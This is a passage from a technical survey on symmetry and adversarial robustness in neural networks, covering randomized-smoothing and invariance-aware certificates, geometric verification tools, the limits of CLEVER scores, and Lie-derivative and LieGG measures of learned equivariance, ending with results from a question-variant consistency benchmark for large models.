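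The classifier's output can depend only on rotation-invariant statistics. The simplest are the mean brightness values of the rings, which correspond to the DC component. The rest describe how brightness varies around each ring and how those variations line up between rings. To test the two kinds separately, Krumtünger and colleagues trained some models on images with the pixels shuffled within each ring, which preserves only the means, and others on images with the means subtracted. The models trained on shuffled images were less robust than models trained on normal images. The models trained without the means were more robust, though less accurate on clean images.

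Removing the ring means from the readout of a normally trained model improved robustness against attacks built on four classical networks, and it preserved clean accuracy better than adversarial training did. The model was as rotation-invariant as before, so, as with the two dots, robustness depended on which invariant feature the classifier used. But all the attacks were transfer attacks, computed on another model without access to the target, so a direct attack might do much more damage. The experiment also had no matching quantum model without the symmetry, so it can't show whether invariance itself raised or lowered robustness.

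Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that equivariant layers improved robustness. Their better-performing design runs equivariant layers alongside ordinary ones and merges the results. The ordinary branch can respond to orientation, so the whole network needn't be invariant and the orbit-distance limit needn't apply to it. The result is therefore compatible with the limit, but it counts against any general rule that more symmetry in the architecture means less robustness.

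*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) presents a vision transformer that is nearly invariant to shifts, including shifts by fractions of a pixel. Under the worst shift an attacker could choose, up to six pixels in each direction, the small version lost less than 1% of its accuracy in relative terms, compared with 14% for the ordinary transformer. This attack only moves the image, so the result doesn't show whether the added invariance makes norm-bounded perturbations more or less effective.

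## Robustness certificates that use symmetry

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated set changes a network's prediction. It can therefore give a lower bound on the robust radius, whereas an attack can give only an upper bound. If the network is exactly invariant, a certificate for a ball around an input also covers every transformed copy of that ball. This can make the certified set far larger, though the ball around the input usually stays the same size.

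### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier, the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier with a certified radius. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the base classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the base classifier returns that label with probability p > ½. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the smoothed label is then the same everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

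R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For example, let σ = 0.5 and suppose the classifier labels 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph "cat". Then p is at least 0.897 with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.26, no perturbation shorter than 0.63 changes the smoothed label.

Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all base classifiers that return "cat" with probability p before the move, the worst case for the proof is one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability of "cat" falls the most, to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ < R.

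Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter applied the method to ImageNet with a 50-layer network. For each noise level, the table lists the ℓ2 radii at which that level did best and the share of images that the smoothed classifier provably classifies correctly at each radius.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 |
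| 1 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. Sampling also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the 99.9% confidence bound on p stays just below 1 and R can't exceed about 3.8σ. Certification by sampling is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 ImageNet images at over 1,500 GPU-hours, and instead trains a second network to predict the result of the vote.

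For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same p makes the smoothed label change. Certifying a larger set therefore requires knowing more about the base classifier than p. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a limit on how fast the classifier's output can change, and a symmetry can also be used.

### Certificates for invariant classifiers

Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) were the first to use invariance in this way, in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*. They work mainly with point clouds, which are lists of N points in two or three dimensions, such as the output of a laser scanner. They represent each cloud as a matrix X with one row per point, and measure the size of a perturbation by the ℓ2 norm of all its entries.

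The smoothed classifier must also be invariant, and it is for rotations, reflections, translations and reorderings of the points. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so rotating the noisy copies of X gives the same distribution as adding noise to the rotated X. The base classifier gives a copy and its rotated version the same label, so the vote is the same for X and the rotated X.

The simpler of their two certificates is orbit-based. If the smoothed label is constant on a ball of radius r around X, and some transformation in the group moves X′ into that ball, then X′ has the same label as X. The certified set is therefore the union of all transformed copies of the ball. When the group preserves distances, this set consists of every input whose orbit distance from X is less than r.

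Suppose two points lie on a line at 0 and 1, with r = 0.5, and an attacker moves them to 3.1 and 3.9. This perturbation has length 4.2, which is far outside the ball, but translating both points back by 3 puts them at 0.1 and 0.9, a distance of 0.14 from the original, so the prediction is safe. The ordinary certificate covers a disc in the plane of possible positions, while the orbit-based one covers an infinitely long strip of the same width. A perturbation that only changes the distance between the points gets no extra protection.

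The second certificate is tight, meaning that it is the strongest that follows from p and the invariance. The worst-case base classifier in the ordinary proof has a flat boundary. If that classifier lacks the known symmetry, it can't be the actual base classifier, and the worst case among invariant classifiers may be milder.

For translations, the tight certificate is no stronger than the orbit-based one. The worst-case classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the part of the perturbation that remains after removing the shift common to all points. Translating the whole cloud moves it parallel to this boundary, so the classifier is already translation-invariant. A flat boundary isn't rotation-invariant, however, so for rotations the tight certificate is strictly stronger unless X′ is a rotated copy of X.

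The worst rotation-invariant classifier compares a noisy cloud Z with X and X′ in all orientations. It computes

β_X(Z) = ∫ exp(⟨gZ, X⟩/σ²) dg,

where the integral runs over all rotations g and ⟨gZ, X⟩ is the sum of products of matching entries. It returns the original label if β_X′(Z)/β_X(Z) is at most a threshold κ, chosen so that the label has probability p around X. The certificate holds if the label's probability around X′ is still above ½. In two dimensions the integral has a closed form, and drawing 100,000 samples for the remaining estimate takes under a second.

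The tight certificate can cover much larger changes than the ordinary one when the noise is large compared with the cloud. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.8 and a cloud of norm 0.01, the ordinary certificate covers a pure change of scale up to a length of about 0.4, and the tight one up to 0.73. But the clouds in the experiments have average norms of 10.67 for MNIST digits and 19.17 for ModelNet40, a collection of computer-aided design models in 40 categories. At that scale, noise large enough to give the tight certificate an advantage destroys accuracy. With less noise, the copies cover only a short, nearly straight piece of the orbit. Rotations then act almost like translations, which probably explains why the advantage disappears.

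The practical gain therefore comes from the orbit-based certificate. Schuchardt and Günnemann added random perturbations of length 0.1 to point clouds, rotated the results by up to 10 degrees, and certified them with σ = 0.1. At 2 degrees, the ordinary certificate covered almost none of them. This is expected for MNIST, because a 2-degree rotation moves a cloud of average norm by 0.37, while the ordinary certificate can cover a distance of at most about 0.32 with 10,000 noisy copies. Both symmetry-based certificates gave nearly constant results at every angle, and no sample could be guaranteed only by the tight one.

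These certificates require exact invariance. Schuchardt and Günnemann built it in by centring each point cloud, aligning it with its principal axes and averaging the network's outputs over the possible poses. Training alone may not produce even approximate invariance. In an experiment on image-to-image maps, *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (2026) found that networks with built-in equivariance remained equivariant to within 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ after training, whereas unconstrained networks made large errors under rotations and reflections.

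### Redefining robustness for equivariant tasks

A proof that a prediction stays constant is useful only if the prediction should stay constant. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann argue that the usual definition of robustness fails in two ways when the task is equivariant.

The usual count of edge changes can overstate the difference between two graphs. For example, a graph with four nodes and the edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 is a path. Swapping the names of nodes 2 and 3 gives the edges 1–3, 2–3 and 2–4. This counts as four changes, because two edges were removed and two were added, but the graph is still the same path.

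The usual definition can also measure outputs wrongly. If a network predicts a person's trajectory from drone footage and the drone turns, the predicted trajectory should turn with the image. The usual definition would count this correct response as a failure and count an unchanged prediction as robust.

For inputs, they look for a new distance that meets three requirements:

1. It doesn't change when a task symmetry transforms x′.
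2. It is never larger than the original distance.
3. It is as large as the first two requirements allow.

The orbit distance is the only solution. Any distance that meets the first requirement places x′ and gx′ equally far from x, and by the second requirement this value is at most the original distance between x and gx′. Since this holds for every g, the value is at most the smallest of these original distances, which is the orbit distance. For graphs, the orbit distance is the graph edit distance, the number of edges one must add or remove to make two graphs identical except for node names.

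Orbit distance won't do for outputs, because a network that rotated its predictions at random would look perfect. The definition instead undoes the particular transformation applied to the input. A prediction f(x) is robust with budget ε and tolerance τ if

d_out(f(x), ρ(g)⁻¹f(gx′)) ≤ τ

for every x′ within the original distance ε of x and every g in the task's symmetry group. Here d_out is a distance between outputs. If the group contains only the identity, this is ordinary robustness. If ε = 0, it limits how far the network deviates from exact equivariance at x.

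Checking this condition directly would be hard, since even deciding whether a graph edit distance is below a given value is NP-hard. But if the network has the task's symmetries, the group drops out of the condition. By equivariance,

ρ(g)⁻¹f(gx′) = ρ(g)⁻¹ρ(g)f(x′) = f(x′),

so the condition becomes d_out(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ τ, which is ordinary robustness. Any ordinary certificate for an equivariant network is therefore also a certificate under the new definition. For example, a proof that an equivariant graph network withstands three edge changes also proves that it withstands a graph edit distance of three.

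This result makes robustness easier to prove for these tasks, but it doesn't increase the budget ε at which the network is robust. The result also depends on knowing the task's symmetries. The orbit-based certificate of 2022 needs only the network's symmetries, so for a classifier that is invariant to half turns, it would certify that a 6 keeps its label when rotated into a 9.

Smoothing preserves equivariance only if the method for combining the noisy outputs also preserves it. Majority voting works for labels, but taking the median of each coordinate fails for vectors that should rotate. For example, the coordinatewise median of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) is (1, 1), which has length 1.41. Rotating all three vectors by 45 degrees should leave that length unchanged, but the new median has length 0.71. Center smoothing avoids this problem by returning the centre of the smallest ball that contains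 at least half of the outputs.

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann tested the approach on three kinds of data:

- **Point clouds.** Two permutation-invariant networks, PointNet and DGCNN, kept an accuracy above 80% on ModelNet40 after smoothing with σ = 0.2. The guarantees hold for distances measured after the best matching of points, and they were considerably stronger for DGCNN.
- **Molecules.** DimeNet++ predicts the force on each atom, and its predictions rotate with the molecule. For position errors of up to 2 femtometres, the average certified change in the forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's average test error.
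- **Graphs.** A two-layer graph network classified the papers in a citation network called Cora-ML. Making it more expensive for the attacker to insert edges greatly increased certified accuracy at a fixed budget, while the price of deletions made almost no difference.

The certified radii for molecules are tiny compared with a typical chemical bond, which is over 100,000 femtometres long, so the guarantee covers rounding errors in a simulation but not the ordinary vibration of atoms. However, Schuchardt and his coauthors say they are mainly concerned with measurement and simulation errors rather than attackers.

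They take the graph result as a sign that insertions are the more effective attack. The smoothing noise may also contribute to this result, because it deleted each edge with probability 80% and inserted each missing edge with probability 0.1%, which makes deletions easier to certify against. However, a deterministic certificate, which uses no noise, showed a similar pattern for changes to the papers' attributes. The main experiments used only networks with the right symmetries, so they can't show whether equivariance itself increases certified budgets.

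### Certificates for a range of transformations

Another kind of certificate guarantees that the label stays the same under a range of transformations, such as every rotation of an image by up to 30 degrees. The network's scores may still change, so the network needn't be invariant.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present a fast tool of this kind, Super-DeepG, which they intend for networks that detect runways as an aircraft lands. As the image turns, each pixel's value follows a curve that depends on the angle. The tool encloses the curve between two straight lines in three steps:

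1. It computes the pixel's value at a few sample angles and fits one line below these values and one above them.
2. It bounds how fast the gap between the curve and each line can change with the angle.
3. It uses this bound to move the lines apart until the curve can't cross them between samples.

For instance, if the gap changes by at most 0.5 per degree and the tool checks it every 0.1 degrees, the gap at any angle is within 0.025 of its value at the nearest checked angle. A standard verifier then carries the lines for all pixels through the network and checks that the correct class keeps the highest score.

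The table shows results for the first 100 test images of each data set.

| Images and range | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation by up to 30° either way | 98% | 98% | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation by up to 10° either way | 74% | 65% | 1.90 s |
| MNIST, shifts of up to 1 pixel along each axis | 99% | 98% | 1.34 s |

An earlier tool, DeepG, took 211 seconds per image for the first of these tasks. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, for a network that had no special training for rotations.

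The lines also enclose many images that aren't rotations of the original, so the tool can fail to certify a prediction that is safe. Splitting the range of angles into smaller pieces reduces this problem. On MNIST, the tool certified 86% of images with 6-degree pieces and 98% with 1-degree pieces.

Norm-ball certificates and rotation certificates cover different perturbations. A norm ball contains small changes in every direction of input space, while the rotations of one image form a single curve, most of which lies far outside any ball a certificate could cover. But the rotation certificate does not protect against an attacker who rotates the image and then adds faint noise. The orbit-based certificate does cover that combination, but it requires exact invariance. A certificate for rotations of up to 30 degrees also does not establish a symmetry group, because two 20-degree rotations combine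 into a 40-degree rotation, which is outside the certified range.

Changes in camera viewpoint are harder to certify than flat rotations. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tested existing benchmark networks on views from a camera that turns by up to 5 degrees. When the camera rolled, which rotates the image, 61% of MNIST cases and 69% of CIFAR-10 cases were provably safe. When it pitched up or down, the figures were 5% and 10%. The verifier certified no cases for networks that classify traffic signs, although it ran out of time on many of them.

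Smoothing can also be applied here by drawing random angles instead of random pixel noise. The resulting guarantee holds with high probability, while Super-DeepG's is certain. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) continues work in this area.

### Why a CLEVER score isn't a certificate

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, a robustness score for networks too large to verify. The score starts from a valid bound, the margin over another class divided by L, where L is the maximum norm of that margin's gradient in a ball around x. If the true L or any larger value were used, the smallest such bound over all other classes would certify robustness to perturbations within the ball.

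CLEVER estimates L from samples. It draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5, computes the gradient at each point and records the largest gradient length in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit, to these maxima and takes the fitted limit as L. If the samples miss a region where the gradient is larger, this estimate may be too small and the score too high.

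It is easy to miss such places in high dimensions. An ImageNet input of the usual size has 150,528 values. In a ball of radius 5 with that many dimensions, virtually all of the volume lies within 0.1% of the radius from the surface, so uniformly drawn points are all about 5 away from x. On the ImageNet networks that Weng and colleagues tested, the stronger of their two attacks needed ℓ2 perturbations averaging less than 1.

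Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a counterexample that works in any dimension. It rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels before passing the image to a fragile network. The predictions hardly change, but the output becomes piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The gradients CLEVER samples are then all zero, and it rates the network as extremely robust. Rounding violates CLEVER's assumption that the function has no jumps, so Goodfellow also replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. This version satisfies the assumption, and if the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will almost certainly miss them.

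The original experiments already contained false bounds. On 25% of images, the ℓ2 score for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, was higher than the length of a successful attack aimed at the least likely class. For two other networks, this happened on 4% of images. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small, but any excess means that the score isn't a lower bound for that image.

A follow-up paper, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), deals with gradient masking by substituting a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. This helps if the user knows which step hides the gradient. The result is still an estimate, so the robustness that Wang and colleagues derive from CLEVER for equivariant networks is not guaranteed, although they call it "certified".

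### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Most recent improvements in certificates don't use symmetry, and none seems to have extended the invariance-aware approach to large image classifiers. The closest case is *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which certifies a rotation-equivariant network that predicts the angle of a rotated MNIST digit. Its average certified radius was 1.76 times that of an earlier smoothing method, and it was larger for 94 of 100 test images. Both methods certified the same network, so the improvement comes from the certification method and isn't evidence that equivariance helps.

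The largest models use shifts because they preserve distances exactly. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales certified networks to billions of parameters by building them from operations that can't increase distances between inputs. This limits the network's sensitivity, so a large enough margin gives a certificate without random sampling. Some of these operations shift a few channels of the image by one position, with wrap-around. But each block also adds a signal that depends on position, so the network needn't be shift-invariant.

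*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the noise level in randomized smoothing can vary between inputs if it is constant within each certified region. Varying the noise in this way gives good results at both small and large radii. Combining this with an orbit-based certificate would also require the noise level to be constant along each orbit, or the smoothed classifier could lose its invariance. For graphs, *AuditVotes* (2025) aims to reduce the accuracy lost to smoothing.

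## Measuring which changes trained networks ignore

Orbit-based certificates require exact invariance, which most trained networks lack. The symmetries their designers intended often hold only roughly, and training adds approximate symmetries that nobody designed. Researchers can measure how strongly a network responds to a chosen transformation, or analyze the network to find which transformations it ignores. Most of these measurements are averages over a data set, so they don't bound the network's response at the worst input.

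### Why designed symmetries fail and others appear

A pooling step with a stride of 2 keeps only every second pixel, which breaks a convolutional network's equivariance to shifts by an odd number of pixels. If an image has alternating black and white columns, moving it sideways by one pixel can turn the pooled output from uniform black to uniform white.

The cause is aliasing. A row of M samples can represent waves of up to M/2 cycles, and a wave faster than that looks like a slower one. For example, if a wave has three cycles across eight samples and a layer drops every second sample, the remaining four fit a wave with one cycle. Moving the original wave one sample to the right should move the coarse wave half a sample to the right, but it moves the coarse wave one and a half samples to the left, which puts peaks where troughs should be.

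Nonlinearities can cause aliasing too. ReLU preserves equivariance to whole-pixel shifts, but a half-pixel shift requires interpolating between pixels. Applying ReLU to a three-cycle wave adds a six-cycle wave, which eight samples can't represent, so interpolating between those samples gives the wrong values.

Padding breaks the symmetry at the borders. If a layer surrounds the image with zeros, a 3×3 averaging filter turns a uniform image of value 1 into 1 in the interior, 2/3 along the edges and 4/9 in the corners. Later layers can use these differences to locate the border.

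A network can also learn a symmetry that its architecture lacks. If the training set contains objects at many positions and angles, and their labels don't depend on either, fitting those labels makes the output more nearly constant along parts of each orbit. The same behaviour is not guaranteed on inputs unlike the training data.

### The Lie derivative

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how far a network is from being equivariant to a continuous transformation. Let gₜ = exp(tA). The Lie derivative of a network f at x is

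ℒf(x) = d/dt [ρ(gₜ)⁻¹ f(gₜx)] at t = 0.

To compute the Lie derivative, one transforms the input slightly, runs the network, undoes the change the output should have undergone, and finds how fast the result moves away from f(x). If the output should stay constant, ρ does nothing and the Lie derivative is ∇f(x) · Ax, which is zero for an exact symmetry. For example, let f(x) = x₁ and let A generate counterclockwise rotations. At (3, 4) the Lie derivative is −4, so a rotation by 0.01 radians lowers f by about 0.04.

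The local equivariance error (LEE) is the average of ‖ℒf(x)‖² over a data set, divided by the number of outputs. If the Lie derivative is zero at every input for every generator, the network is exactly equivariant to all transformations the generators produce. A zero LEE is weaker evidence of equivariance because it covers only the sampled images.

The measure also captures aliasing. When downsampling turns a wave of frequency n and amplitude H into one of frequency n′, the wave's squared error under a horizontal shift at speed v is (2πv(n′ − n))²H². Waves with frequencies low enough for the coarser grid keep their frequency and add no error. In the example above, n is 3 and n′ is −1, where the minus sign means the wave travels in the opposite direction.

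Like an ordinary derivative, the Lie derivative obeys a chain rule. If a layer h feeds into a layer f,

ℒ(f ∘ h)(x) = (ℒf)(h(x)) + J_f ℒh(x),

where J_f is the matrix of derivatives of f at h(x). Repeating this for every layer writes the whole network's error as a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the error that the layer introduces, magnified or reduced by the layers after it.

The terms from different layers can cancel. For example, suppose the first layer is h(x) = (x₁, 2x₂), which stretches the plane vertically, and the second is f(z) = z₁² + z₂²/4. Their composition, f(h(x)) = x₁² + x₂², is exactly rotation-invariant, but at x = (1, 1) the first layer contributes +3 and the second −3. A large contribution from one layer therefore doesn't prove that removing it would make the network more equivariant.

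### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

In the convolutional networks that Gruver and colleagues analyzed this way, much of the error under shifts came from downsampling and nonlinearities. In vision transformers, the largest share came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches and is in effect a convolution with a very large stride. For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the layers' shares of the error were almost the same under rotation and scaling as under shifts. This suggests that aliasing also causes error under transformations other than shifts.

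Gruver and colleagues then measured 410 image classifiers. More accurate models had lower equivariance error, and among models of equal accuracy, convolutional networks were not significantly more shift-equivariant than vision transformers. The same held for rotation and shearing. Blur-Pool, a filter that removes the highest frequencies before downsampling, reduced the error, but larger models, more data and better training recipes could reduce it by as much or more. Some of those recipes blend pairs of training images, which has no obvious connection to shifts.

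One reason for caution is that Gruver and colleagues define the network's outputs as probabilities, so a more confident network gets a lower error even if its scores are just as sensitive. A probability p changes at p(1 − p) times the rate of the underlying two-class score, a factor of 0.21 when p = 0.7 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. Confidence probably doesn't explain the whole trend, because the trend also appeared when they counted how often whole-pixel shifts of up to 10 pixels changed the predicted label.

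Learned equivariance weakened away from the training data. The equivariance error was higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images unlike either. These gaps were similar for convolutional networks and transformers. Learning can still work well with suitable data, though. A vision transformer with general pretraining and 100 epochs of further training on rotated digits reached an error rate of 1.14%, half that of Cohen and Welling's original G-CNN. The best network with built-in rotation symmetry in the comparison reached 0.68%.

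*Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapts the same measure and its layer-by-layer breakdown to changes in sampling frequency.

### Recovering the generators with LieGG

The Lie derivative requires a choice of transformation in advance. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, treat the generator as the unknown instead. For a network with one output F, they look for a matrix A that satisfies

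∇F(x) · Ax = Σᵢⱼ (∂F/∂xᵢ) Aᵢⱼ xⱼ = 0

at every data point x. The gradient and the data point are known, so each point gives one linear equation in the entries of A.

Suppose a network with two inputs has learned F(x) = x₁² + x₂². Three data points are enough to find its symmetry.

| Data point | Gradient | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2A₁₁ = 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 2A₂₂ = 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.72A₁₁ + 0.96A₁₂ + 0.96A₂₁ + 1.28A₂₂ = 0 |

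The diagonal entries are zero and A₁₂ = −A₂₁, so every solution is a multiple of the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which generates rotations. If the network had learned x₁² + 4x₂² instead, the same procedure would give the matrix with rows (0, −4) and (1, 0), which generates motion around ellipses.

A trained network satisfies such equations only approximately. Moskalev and colleagues therefore stack them into a matrix with one row per data point and compute its singular value decomposition. Each singular value σ corresponds to a candidate generator of unit length. When N data points are transformed by a small amount t along that generator, the mean squared change in the output is about t²σ²/N. The generator with the smallest singular value therefore has the lowest LEE, and Moskalev and colleagues call its σ²/N the symmetry variance. If the true symmetry is known, they also measure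 the symmetry bias, which is the distance between the recovered generator and the nearest true one.

With too few data points, the method finds symmetries that aren't there. Given only the first two points in the table, it would also accept the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which stretches the plane along one diagonal. For 28×28 images, A has 784² = 614,656 entries, far more than the number of images in the usual data sets. The solutions would also include every kernel symmetry of the first layer. Moskalev and colleagues instead let a 2×2 matrix act on the pixel coordinates, which leaves four unknowns and covers rotation, scaling and shearing about the origin, but not shifts.

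The first test of LieGG used an artificial function of two five-dimensional vectors that doesn't change when both rotate together. An ordinary fully connected network learned the function, and the generators LieGG recovered from it were almost exactly those of rotation, even with little training data. More data made the network more invariant.

On rotated handwritten digits, LieGG recovered rotation as a symmetry of both a two-layer and a six-layer network. The symmetry recovered from the two-layer network also included some scaling and shearing, and neither network was fully invariant. Across networks with 40,000 to 200,000 parameters, larger ones tended to learn cleaner symmetries. More accurate networks tended to have lower symmetry variance, but the correlation was moderate (−0.49), and some equally accurate networks had learned different symmetries.

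LieGG can't find mirror reflections, because no continuous family of invertible linear transformations connects them to the identity. Moskalev and colleagues tested it only on fully connected networks. Later work extends the approach. *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (2023) connects LieGG to the Lie derivative and generalises it to nonlinear transformations. *Symmetry Discovery for Different Data Types* (2024) recovers equivariance as well as invariance and tests this on particle physics data. *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (2026) trains an operator to estimate a function's symmetries, including those that hold only locally, from a finite set of observations.

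### Finding symmetries in pairs of images

In *Type-II neural symmetry detection with Lie theory*, Gabel, Quax and Gavves (2025) look for symmetries in data instead of in a trained classifier. Their method takes a set of image pairs, where the second image is a transformed version of the first, and recovers the generator that all pairs share and the distribution of transformation sizes, such as rotation angles. "Type-II" refers to a longer-term aim, a network that learns which weights to share as well as their values.

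An encoder compresses the first image into a short list of numbers z. A separate network takes both images as input and estimates the size t of the transformation. The method then multiplies z by exp(tG), where G is the shared generator, and a decoder turns the result into a prediction of the second image. Training adjusts all the parts together to reduce the prediction error. G can represent rotation, scaling, shifts, shearing and some transformations that bend straight lines.

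The data were handwritten digits and telescope images of galaxies. In a harder version, the second image showed a different digit or galaxy of the same class. The predicted images generally looked right, and for pairs made from the same digit, the method recovered the correct peaks in the distribution of sizes. But Gabel and colleagues report that correct generators were hard to obtain. The method worked best for shifts and rarely recovered rotation in the galaxy images. A shear can look much like a rotation over small angles, so a good prediction doesn't guarantee the right generator.

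Even a correct generator would describe only a candidate symmetry of the task. To find out whether a classifier has that symmetry, one would still have to measure the classifier's Lie derivative along the generator.

### Surfaces of constant output

LieGG looks for one matrix that works at every data point. Tron, Couëllan and Puechmorel (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks Through Canonical Riemannian Foliations*, start from each input separately and find the directions in which the output doesn't change there. They use the Fisher information matrix of the output probabilities p_y with respect to the input,

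G(x) = Σ_y p_y (∇log p_y)(∇log p_y)ᵀ.

For a small perturbation δ, ½δᵀG(x)δ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's output distributions at x and x + δ. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

If G(x)v = 0, a small step along v doesn't change any of the probabilities to first order, and v is called a null direction. Images always have many null directions. The ten probabilities of a digit classifier add up to 1, so at most nine can vary independently, which leaves at least 775 null directions out of 784. These directions usually change with x. Where their number stays constant, they join into smooth surfaces along which the probabilities stay the same. Mathematicians call each surface a leaf and the family a foliation.

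Suppose a two-class network gives one class the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), with z = 2x₁ + x₂ − 4. At (1, 2), p = ½ and G has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25). The null direction is (1, −2), and the leaves are the straight lines on which 2x₁ + x₂ is constant. For a rotation-invariant network, the leaves in the plane are typically circles.

If a network has a continuous symmetry group, each orbit of a connected part of that group lies inside a leaf. But almost any smooth network has leaves, and they needn't come from rotations, shifts or any other nameable transformation. As with kernel symmetries, having many null directions doesn't make a network robust.

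The most fragile direction, by this measure, is the eigenvector of G(x) with the largest eigenvalue. Among perturbations of a given small ℓ2 length, one along this eigenvector changes the output distribution most. In the example it is (2, 1), perpendicular to the leaves. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) uses this eigenvector as a one-step attack. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the attacker also has to choose which way to move along it.

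Where the leaves curve, the best direction changes along the way. Tron and colleagues therefore take one step along the eigenvector, then a second step corrected for the curvature. They illustrate this with a network that computes "exclusive or", giving 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Near the centre of the input square, a straight step can cross the region with the other label and land back in one with the original label. In a 2022 version of the paper, the second step raised the share of successful attacks by about half a percentage point over the whole square and by almost one point near the centre. It also helped on handwritten digits, mostly at medium perturbation sizes.

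These gains are small, and part of the idea is familiar. With two classes, the top eigenvector always points along the gradient, so recomputing it after the first step amounts to two steps of gradient ascent, like a very short run of PGD. The published version also reports that the attack beats AutoAttack on digits and CIFAR-10 at every perturbation size. This is surprising for a two-step method, because AutoAttack runs four much longer attacks and succeeds if any one of them does.

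The largest eigenvalue is a poor measure of robustness because greater confidence alone can make a network look almost perfectly insensitive. In a two-class network, the eigenvalue equals p(1 − p)‖∇z‖², where z is the score. If z = 5 at some input, multiplying every score by 10 changes no label or robust radius, but it reduces the eigenvalue there from about 0.007‖∇z‖² to 2 × 10⁻²⁰‖∇z‖², where ∇z is the original gradient.

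### What averages miss

LEE and LieGG's symmetry variance both average over data, and very different networks can have the same average. Suppose one network has a Lie derivative of size 0.1 at every image, and another has 0.01 at 99% of images and 1 at the rest. Their mean squares are almost equal, at 0.0100 and 0.0101. But the second network is ten times as sensitive as the first on one image in a hundred, and an attacker who can choose the image will choose one of those images.

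Lie derivatives also describe only very small transformations of the sampled images. Suppose a classifier's score for an image rotated by an angle θ is cos(9θ), and the sign of the score determines the label. On upright images, where θ = 0, the Lie derivative is exactly zero. Yet the score falls from 1 to zero at 10 degrees and to −1 at 20 degrees, which changes the label. Measuring the Lie derivative on images at all angles or searching for the worst rotation would reveal the problem.

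The largest gap in these measurements is that they leave some directions untested. The function sin(K‖x‖) has an LEE of zero for every rotation, but it can be arbitrarily sensitive to small changes in ‖x‖. Trained networks can behave similarly. The CNN that Kamath and colleagues trained on rotated CIFAR-10 images handled rotations well but had zero accuracy under PGD attack.

### Consistency across variants of a question

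Text has no continuous family of transformations to differentiate, so tests of general models compare their answers to variants of a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four easy questions, some about text and some about images. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the names, the order of clauses or the visual layout. The variants test the same skill, but the correct answer may differ.

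Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times. They then estimated the probability that a model would answer a question correctly once, and the probability that it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The second measure is so strict that a single wrong answer among the 24 for a family lowers the model's score for that family from 1 to 1/3.

| Model | One question, one try | Whole family, four tries each |
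|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

Only part of the drop comes from changing the question. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right in some runs and wrong in others, and half from questions it always got wrong. Failures still depended on the exact variant. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which had 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three questions together had 11 failures in 324 runs. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

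These rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants on which at least one of several earlier models had failed. They also didn't search for the worst possible wording, so a model could do worse than these scores against someone who did.

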